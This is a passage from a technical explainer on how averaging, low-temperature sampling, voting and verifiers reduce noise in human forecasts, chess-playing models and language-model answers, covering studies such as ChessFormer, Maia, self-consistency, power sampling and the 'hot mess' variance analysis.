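| Superforecasters against trained teams | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |
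| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 47% | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Noise reduction accounts for about half of the gains for teamwork and superforecasters, but more than 80% for training, even though the course aimed to cure biases. The common summary that it accounts for about half of all these gains is therefore wrong for training. The paper's own figure of roughly 50% is instead the share by which a group's Brier score would fall if the group eliminated all its noise on the way to perfect forecasts, with bias and missing information making up about 25% each.

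Superforecasters showed less noise than untrained individuals (0.28 versus 1.02) and had more information (0.60 versus 0.32). Because they were chosen for their past accuracy, the comparison doesn't show that putting ordinary forecasters into elite teams would have the same effect.

The BIN model counts as noise all variation in forecasts that is unrelated to outcomes, which includes overconfidence as well as sampling error. If someone always reports an 80% chance as 95% and a 20% chance as 5%, averaging that person's repeated answers wouldn't remove the error, but the model counts it as noise. Several forecasters can also have noise in common, for example because they read the same irrelevant news story. The shares in the table may therefore overstate how much averaging could help.

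### What averaging gains and loses

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a 2023 follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, used the BIN model to compare ways of combining forecasts from the same tournaments. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by cutting noise. For untrained individuals, less noise improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, while more bias and less information worsened it by 0.02, a net gain of about 0.05.

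The bias arises because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the right forecast is 97%, random errors can push a forecast much further down than up, so the average ends up too close to 50%. Converting each probability to an unbounded scale, averaging the converted values and converting back mostly avoids this problem.

Averaging loses information because it treats every disagreement as noise, even when people disagree because they know different things. It can also lose information when they agree. Suppose an event starts at a 50% probability, and two forecasters each have a separate clue that justifies raising it to 80%. Together the clues justify 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Reaching 94% requires combining what the two people know, which is skill generalization rather than noise reduction.

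In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. These markets reduced bias and noise, and they also extracted more information than any other method Satopää and colleagues tried. For superforecasters, however, averaging did about as well as more complicated statistical methods at most time horizons. Satopää and colleagues think this is because superforecasters already had much the same information, so most of their disagreement was noise.

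### Language models trained to forecast

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the BIN model to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, before and after training. They used 7,076 questions about events in the news. For each question, the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. Training scored these probabilities against what had happened and made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely.

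Turtel and colleagues did this separately with five scoring rules. Under all five, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, but the rules differ in which mistakes they penalize most. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident wrong forecasts much more heavily than the Brier score does. They then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five answers per question. The last three columns give each part's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score.

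| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

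Lower bias was the largest part of the gain under every scoring rule, though only narrowly for Beta(8,8). The rest of the gain came mainly from less noise in the version trained on the logarithmic rule, and from more information in the Brier and Beta(8,8) versions. The Beta(8,8) version became noisier, which offset some of its gain.

Noise reduction accounts for at most about a quarter of any gain here, compared with 45% to 89% in the human results. One likely reason is that only about 28% of the events in the test happened, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did. Learning that most such events don't happen corrects a systematic error rather than reducing noise.

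Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model gave a Brier score of 0.179, about 4% better than its single answers, while single answers from the Brier-trained version were 11% better. The median also reduced the logarithmic version's advantage in noise from 2.6% to 1.3%, as expected if part of that advantage came from varying less between attempts.

The split into three parts depends on the assumption of hidden normal distributions. The parts add up to the improvement the BIN model estimates, which differs from the measured improvement by one or two percentage points, a gap as large as some of the contributions in the table. The main comparison also used only one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, the logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score and again had less noise and bias, while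 the Brier version again had more information.

### Errors that different models share

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective votes in the previous section, the three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

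However, the correlation overstates how much the models share misconceptions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people independently make up probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86 only because neither person can predict the outcomes. Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors of this kind, but they are little evidence of whether the models think alike.

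The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average forecast was about 11 points too high.

Some of the models' leanings may come from people. Spiro sorted the questions into five topics and compared the models' average error on each with the Metaculus crowd's. On questions settled before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated by 25 points on technology, but on health the models overestimated by 12 points and the crowd underestimated by 2. This is weak evidence because, with only five topics, unrelated errors would produce a correlation that strong about 5% of the time. On questions settled after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only about 60 of these, six of them on health.

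## Models trained on players and sources of known skill

Online chess sites rate every player, so researchers can train a model only on games by players of a known strength and then measure how well it plays. On Lichess, a site with a public archive of games, a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about 91%.

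### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) described nine neural networks, called Maia, built to predict the moves human chess players make, including their mistakes. Each was trained on games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Unlike ordinary chess engines, they choose a move without looking ahead through possible continuations.

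The weakest Maia was much stronger than the players it imitated. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the model's rating in fast games as 1487, almost 300 points above the top of the rating band it was trained on. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare it to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. Zhang and colleagues later named this result as the main inspiration for their chess experiments.

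Anderson and colleagues also wrote that every Maia plays above its rating band, but the strongest one's Lichess rating has since fallen to 1686, over 200 points below the players it was trained on. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess user gave three of the networks 20,552 chess puzzles. The networks trained on 1100-, 1500- and 1900-rated players performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435, a range of only 24 points.

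One likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead and the networks don't. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added look-ahead search to Maia, which made it stronger and better at predicting human moves. The improvement in prediction was larger for players rated above its training band. Each Maia version's rating therefore probably combines a gain from leaving out the scattered mistakes of the players it was trained on with a loss from failing to learn everything they do. The gain is larger than the loss for the 1100 version but smaller for the 1900 version.

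### ChessFormer

The Maia bots' ratings came from games against whoever chose to play them. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with models they called ChessFormer, which are unrelated to *Chessformer* (2026). Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of games one character at a time. The training data gave only the moves and result of each game, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

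Zhang and colleagues drew the games from about a billion that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. They rated each model over 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. To put the results on Lichess's scale, they first rated the Stockfish levels against Maia bots, which gave ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of about 45 to 59 points. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries.

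At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always writes its most likely next character, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The 1000 model played 450 to 500 points above the best players it was trained on, a lead far outside the margins of error and large enough to expect a score of more than 90% against them. It exceeded its cap only at low temperatures, as the theory of low-temperature voting predicts.

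To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model played against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. They compared each move the model made with 100 alternatives sampled from it at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. The last three columns give the share of moves that were among Stockfish's top choices.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Best move | Top three | Top five |
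|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The model made about 38 moves a game, so the gains add up to roughly 80 points of winning chance, which is how a small gain per move can raise a rating by hundreds of points. Lowering the temperature hardly mattered in most positions, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than 5 points. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder loses the game, so a model that avoids that blunder gains a lot from a single move.

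Both settings use the same trained network, so lowering the temperature can't have added any chess knowledge. Even at the low setting, the model missed Stockfish's best move 70% of the time. Its gain over its own ordinary sampling is noise reduction, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe it.

Zhang and colleagues' model may also have benefited from estimating players' skill. They reused the code of a very similar model, which Karvonen (2024) trained in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. From that model's internal activity, Karvonen could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. The model had learned to estimate skill because this helps to predict players' next moves. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, which look like very weak play, the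 model beat Stockfish's lowest level only 16.7% of the time. Shifting its internal activity towards "high skill" raised this to 43.2%.

A ChessFormer that has played well so far in a game may likewise predict the moves of the stronger players in its data. This would be a form of skill selection, which Zhang and colleagues' theory leaves out. Skill selection alone could bring the model up to the level of the best players in its data, but not 450 points above them.

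### Why the 1500 model gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If so, the difference between 1500 and 2000 would be mostly knowledge, which a vote among 1500-rated players can't supply.

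As evidence, they measured how much players vary in their choice of move in the same position. If a position has $n$ legal moves and players choose move $y$ with frequency $p(y)$, the normalized entropy is

$$H = \frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 n}.$$

The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. With 32 legal moves, it is 0.2 if players split evenly between two of them and 0.4 if they split evenly between four. The average was highest in the games capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as it should be if the explanation is correct.

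However, this measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 for each cap. It therefore omits most of the middlegame, where positions rarely recur and many of the decisive blunders happen. It also gives the same score to players who split evenly between two good openings and players who split evenly between a good move and a blunder, though only the second group has errors for a vote to remove.

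The three sets of games differ in skill as well as diversity, and Zhang and colleagues never varied one while holding the other fixed. Their toy model doesn't separate the two either. Five simulated experts sort random points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beats the best expert when the experts disagree a lot and the temperature is low. But Zhang and colleagues increase the disagreement by adding larger errors to the experts' rules, which also makes each expert worse.

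The 1500 model may also have reached the limit of what a model like it can learn from human games. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model learned from games averaging 1690 but won only 64% to 70% of its games against a Stockfish level rated about 1300, and Karvonen says it plays below the average skill in its data. Palmheden and Persson trained two models on unfiltered games and one on games rated above 1800, and all three played at about 1400 to 1500. If ChessFormer has a similar limit, the 1000 and 1300 models would stop at 1500 because of it, and the 1500 model could not play better than the players it learned from.

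Model size alone doesn't determine any such limit. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates that another small model by Karvonen, trained on games in which a strong engine always played White, plays at about 2000 as White. The model lost every game as Black. The paper also rates a larger chess model based on Llama, Meta's family of language models, at 2630. Training a larger model on the same games capped at 1500 would help decide between the two explanations. If that model also stopped at 1500, the data would be the likelier cause.

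### Blunders that weak players share

Noise reduction removes weak players' blunders only to the extent that the blunders differ from player to player, and many are shared. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which a weak player's most likely move is a blunder. They used Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as input and predicts how people at that level would move. In each position, its top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at the highest. At the lowest rating setting, lowering the temperature would make the model play the blunder every time.

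Jiao and colleagues then tested whether Maia-2's internal activity lacks the information that matters in these positions when it imitates weak players. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from that activity, with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. They then retrained only the network's last layer, separately for 71 of the concepts, to output the best move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activity from the highest setting still raised it to 80.0%.

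So a model that imitates weak players can encode much more knowledge than its moves suggest. Its error here is systematic, so no amount of voting would fix it. The result doesn't show a model surpassing the players it learned from, because Maia-2 learned from players at all levels and the test used only positions that it already got right at the highest setting. Nobody has shown that a model trained only on 1000-rated players holds similar knowledge.

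### Reading comprehension

Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on ordinary language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and accuracy improved as the temperature fell. Lowering the temperature can therefore also help with text, and in models over 100 times the size of ChessFormer. The result doesn't show that the models outperformed the people they learned from, because nobody knows how skilled those people were.

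### Simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the experts. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. This produced about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, none of which could have been in a model's earlier training data. Simulated experts then wrote short paragraphs about the entities, each expert drawing on its own set of true and false beliefs. After training on these paragraphs, a model had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is ...".

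In the noise-reduction experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and had a randomly chosen wrong answer for each of the others. A GPT-2 model (an early OpenAI language model) trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts was right more than 80% of the time at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to 20%.

The number of experts matters because the correct answer for each fact needs enough votes to stand out. If no two experts gave the same wrong answer, a vote among ten such experts would be right about 65% of the time, and a vote among 100 almost always. The trained model got most, but not all, of that benefit. Accuracy rose with the number of experts while each expert's skill stayed the same, so this experiment isolates the effect of diversity, which the chess experiments did not.

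For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and made each expert better at some topics than at others. An expert who knew a share $s$ of a topic wrote down each fact in it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, experts write about a topic in proportion to how much they know, and at lower values they write more about things they don't know. Suppose one specialist knows 90% of a topic and nine other people each know 10% of it. At $\alpha = 1$, half of what they write about the topic is true. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the specialist writes about as much as before, but the others write almost three times as much, and the share that is true falls to 31%.

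Abreu and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1, with experts who knew 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose steadily with $\alpha$ and, with enough experts, approached 100%. They present this as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But their method seems to pick wrong answers at random, as in the noise-reduction experiment. The errors would then still partly cancel, so noise reduction may account for some of the gain. A harder test would give all the non-experts the same wrong answer.

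### Questions that no expert could answer

For skill generalization, each expert knew one topic perfectly and nothing else. The test questions chained two facts from different topics, so no expert could answer them. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's topic.

| Method | Accuracy on two-step questions across topics |
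|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Trained model, answering directly | 34% |
| The same, with single facts also phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model got nearly all the single facts right, so its difficulty was in combining them. The 34% is also too high as a measure of how often it combined them, because guessing would get some questions right. If the model got all of those right, it combined facts successfully on only about 18% of the others.

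This result doesn't fit the simple theory very well. With 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, Abreu and colleagues' condition for chaining facts holds if its fixed term is below 25,500. Yet accuracy rose gradually, without a jump, as they added examples.

Written reasoning helped because, as the theory suggests, it turns generalization into selection. For example, one question was which award the screenwriter of the fictional film Glyndor Aetheralis received. No expert linked the film to the award, but the film expert named the screenwriter. Once the model has written down that name, it needs only a fact from the awards expert.

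Giving the final answer is a new capability compared with either expert alone, but not compared with the two working together, since one could tell the other the screenwriter's name.

None of these experiments could detect what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery. The experts' knowledge came from the examiner's list of true facts, so every correct answer is either something an expert wrote or a chain of such things. A model that found an unrecorded fact, or a better method than any expert's, would get no credit for it. The model also had no way to find one, because it only read the experts' paragraphs and couldn't test its ideas. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, could test its ideas by playing chess against itself, and it became stronger than any human.

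### Random and consistent errors in larger models

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much the type of error matters. The training data contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, so a model that copied the data exactly would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Krestnikov compared the correct solution's probability with the total for all the wrong solutions that could have appeared. Comparing it only with the wrong solution in the data makes models look much better than they are, because when a model spreads probability thinly over many wrong solutions, the correct one is more probable than any single wrong one.

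A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were random, and 49%, after adjusting for length, when the errors all followed one false rule. So imperfect copying can remove a little noise even without a lower temperature. Smaller models did not show this benefit on this data, partly because they assigned some probability to solutions that did not appear in it.

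Taking the most likely character at each step widened the difference. The model trained on random errors then solved 53% of test problems, and the one trained on the false rule solved 36%. When the false rule was also more common than the truth, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

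Krestnikov repeated the main comparison with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution received about 55% to 57% of the probability against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent false rule, so the larger models were no better at rejecting consistent errors. The one exception, among the smaller models, was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation. It lost some probability to the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

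*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models predict clean text almost as well when trained on web text mixed with a lot of incorrect text as when trained on clean text alone. This is consistent with random errors doing little harm, but it doesn't show that the models outperform the people who wrote the clean text.

Model size may matter less than expected for combining facts. In preliminary tests by Abreu and colleagues, larger models were only slightly better at answering two-step questions directly. The researchers also cite a 2023 finding by Press and colleagues that language models can often supply both facts a question needs but fail to combine them, and that this gap doesn't shrink as models grow. Both findings concern answers given without written reasoning. Adding written reasoning made much more difference than size in these experiments.

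The percentages are unlikely to carry over to large language models, mainly because the training data differ. Abreu and colleagues' 100 experts make their mistakes independently, while people on the internet copy from one another and repeat the same myths. Real errors fall somewhere between independent mistakes and Krestnikov's consistent false rule, and nobody has measured where for the text that a large model learns from.

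## Experiments that change only how answers are sampled

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can change how they sample answers from the model without changing the weights. If the model then scores higher, the weights must already have contained what the improvement required, unless something outside the model, such as a verifier, helped choose the answer.

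### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation. Karan and Du compared temperatures of 1 and 0.25 on three small models. The lower temperature raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, from 49.6% to 69.0% on 500 competition problems, cutting its errors by more than a third.

Some of those errors may have had little to do with mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a newer base model, notes that base models often make formatting errors and that their results vary a lot between samples. It therefore scores them on hard problems by pass@k over many attempts.

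Lowering the temperature can improve answers only until it reaches zero, and it can also make them worse. On a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model, lowering the temperature cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29.

### A vote over written reasoning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 written solutions to each question and kept the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

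The 56.5% was already measured at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature can't explain the vote's gain. At temperature zero a model produces a single line of reasoning, but many lines can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model's most likely solution has a probability of 5% and ends in the wrong answer, 20. Ten other solutions have 4% each and all end in the right answer, 18. The remaining 55% is spread over thousands of unlikely solutions, each with its own wrong answer. Temperature zero gives 20, but 18 easily wins a vote over many samples because it has 40% of the total probability.

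Larger models gained more. The vote added 18 points for PaLM but 3 for the much smaller UL2-20B, which started at 4%. On a puzzle about joining letters, UL2-20B scored zero with or without the vote. The method generates 40 times as much text per question and works only when answers can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

More votes add almost nothing beyond about a hundred attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems. They tried choosing the final answer by a plain vote, by a second model's score for each solution, and by a vote weighted by those scores. None of these methods improved by more than one percentage point between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

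### Many attempts and a verifier

Coverage on the same problems kept rising. The table combines Brown and colleagues' results with a later analysis of their data by Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*

| How the final answer is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 27% |
| Majority vote over many attempts | about 43% |
| Perfect verifier, 10 attempts | 61% |
| Perfect verifier, 100 attempts | 82.9% |
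| Perfect verifier, 10,000 attempts | 98.4% |

The perfect verifier was the answer key, so the last three rows are upper limits, not scores a user could get in practice.

Voting discards a right answer that is rarer than some wrong one, but a verifier can still find it because it checks each answer separately. Suppose the right answer comes up 1% of the time and the most common wrong answer 40% of the time. The verifier needs the right answer to appear only once, and the chance that it appears at least once in 300 attempts is 95%. The verifier can therefore correct a systematic error, which averaging cannot do however many answers are sampled.

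A verifier can pick out a right answer that the model rarely produces because it adds information that the model's own answer frequencies lack. The rarer the right answer, the more of the success is due to the verifier. As with any pass@k score, success is weak evidence of the model's ability unless it takes far fewer attempts than blind guessing would. Guessing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about $10^{250}$ attempts to produce one particular 50-token answer, so a model that finds it within 10,000 attempts has done nearly all of the narrowing down.

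Short numerical answers are weaker evidence, because a model can reach them by luck. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to grade-school problems, and found it valid in 96. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong official answer.

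Repeated sampling didn't help every model. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, but eight Pythia models solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

Success is also very uneven across problems. If all 128 competition problems had been equally hard for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its 27% success rate would have given 96% coverage in ten attempts. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding attempts from a second model may not help much either. Iyengar finds a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems.

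For software, a project's own tests can verify each attempted fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues in a set of real bug reports with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

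Tests make mistakes, though, and these put a ceiling on what more attempts can achieve. Suppose an attempt is right with probability $p$, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar shows that its chance of being right after $N$ attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad a = \tau p, \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

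As $N$ grows, this approaches $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are right. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the limit is 99% on a question the model gets right half the time, but 48% on a question it gets right 1% of the time. False acceptances therefore lower the limit most on questions the model rarely gets right, which are the ones where a verifier could help most.

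*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that false rejections matter less because, with more attempts, the verifier will eventually accept a right answer. According to Iyengar's formula, this is entirely true only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a sound proof checker. In the example with $p$ at 1%, a verifier that accepted only 45% of right answers would lower the ceiling from 48% to 31%.

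Using several language models as judges doesn't remove the problem, because their mistakes overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were mistakenly accepted by at least six of eight judges.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du tried to get better answers from a base model without a vote or a verifier. Their method, power sampling, draws whole answers with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the complete answer $x$ and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to a power separately, without accounting for the tokens that could follow. In Karan and Du's two-token example from the first section, with $\alpha = 2$, power sampling picks "a", the first token of the likeliest whole answer, 56% of the time. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature picks "b"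 first 61% of the time.

Computing these probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

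$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$.

4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The table gives accuracy at temperature 1, at temperature 0.25 and with power sampling at $\alpha = 4$, in that order. (The two Qwen models have identical scores at temperature 1 on programming and science, so one pair may be a copying error.)

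| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 → 69.0 → 74.8% | 32.9 → 51.2 → 57.3% | 27.8 → 35.3 → 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 → 62.8 → 70.6% | 32.9 → 52.4 → 62.2% | 27.8 → 30.3 → 31.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 → 47.8 → 50.8% | 21.3 → 58.5 → 73.2% | 27.3 → 29.3 → 36.4% |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the lower temperature alone accounts for 60% to 80% of the total gain. The exception is Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on the science test, which has only 198 questions, so a four-point gain there is about eight questions. Power sampling still did better than low temperature in all nine, and on mathematics it brought the Qwen models close to versions trained on rewards.

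Raising $\alpha$ helps only up to a point. In the earlier example with the answers 18 and 20, the right answer's share rises from 40% at $\alpha = 1$ to about 80% at $\alpha = 4$. It falls to about 10% at $\alpha = 20$ because the single most likely solution, which is wrong, now has most of the probability. Karan and Du likewise got their best results at $\alpha = 4$, though accuracy changed little above 2. They saw no further improvement beyond ten rewrites per block.

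Karan and Du plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics problems, and the curves for ordinary and power sampling met at large $k$, when the model had many attempts per problem. This is what we would expect from sharpening. Power sampling finds right answers in fewer attempts, but it doesn't seem to find any that the model would otherwise never give.

The method also assumes that more probable solutions are more often right, and whether that holds may depend on the model. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by each solution's length-adjusted probability, accuracy was 74.1%, no better than the 74.4% they got by counting every vote equally.

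Power sampling produced almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the ratio grows with answer length. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting only near tokens where the model spreads its probability over several options. Most tokens are almost certain, and on the programming test more than half of the blocks had no token uncertain enough to revisit. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 75.8%, only one point higher than Karan and Du's result. Much of the noise that power sampling can remove therefore seems to come from a few decisions in each answer.

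### How much of the error is noise

The size of these gains depends on how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues, who sampled each question at least 30 times, used their runs to measure the share of error due to variance:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}, \qquad \text{error}(q_i) = \text{bias}(q_i)^2 + \text{variance}(q_i).$$

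The sums run over all questions $q_i$. The paper calls this share "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors cancel out completely on average.

For multiple-choice questions, one way to compute it is to write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, then measure squared distances from the correct answer's list.

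| Chance of each answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70%, one wrong option 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| Right 10%, one wrong option 80%, another 10% | 1.80 | 1.46 | 0.34 | 19% |

The two questions together have a share of 32%, because the formula adds up the variances and the errors before dividing.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Such questions are also harder, so the team compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, split at the median length. The variance share was much higher in the longer runs, though accuracy was about the same.

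*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why long reasoning is less consistent. A long argument may make more answer options look defensible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models. This objection matters for explaining the inconsistency but less for noise reduction, since averaging reduces variance whatever its cause.

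Letting models reason for longer had a different effect: larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the models may use the extra reasoning to catch their own mistakes.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, variance's share of the error fell on the easiest questions and held steady or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Total error fell in every group, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance.

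*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post by the forum user RobertM, objects to the claim in the paper's summary that larger models are often less consistent. Google's larger Gemma 3 models, for example, were more consistent than the smaller ones on four of the five groups of questions. The post also points out that the share of error that comes from variance could be high even in a nearly perfect model, if its few remaining errors were mostly variance. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that this share is separate from the overall error rate. He called the relation with model size complex and the relation with length extremely robust. The team has since revised its summary to describe the relation with model size as inconsistent.

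*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* criticizes the measure for combining failures with different causes and remedies. The hot mess paper's method gives this criticism some support. On the multiple-choice tests, the 30 runs used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three runs per set. The variance therefore includes the effect of the prompt as well as random sampling, and repeating a single prompt would average out only part of it.

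Averaging can remove at most this share of a model's squared error. For the first question in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.42 to about 0.01 and the share from 70% to about 7%. The study therefore suggests that noise reduction can remove the largest proportion of error where reasoning is long, and that on hard questions this proportion won't necessarily be smaller for larger models. But the models date from 2025, so the exact proportions may be different now.

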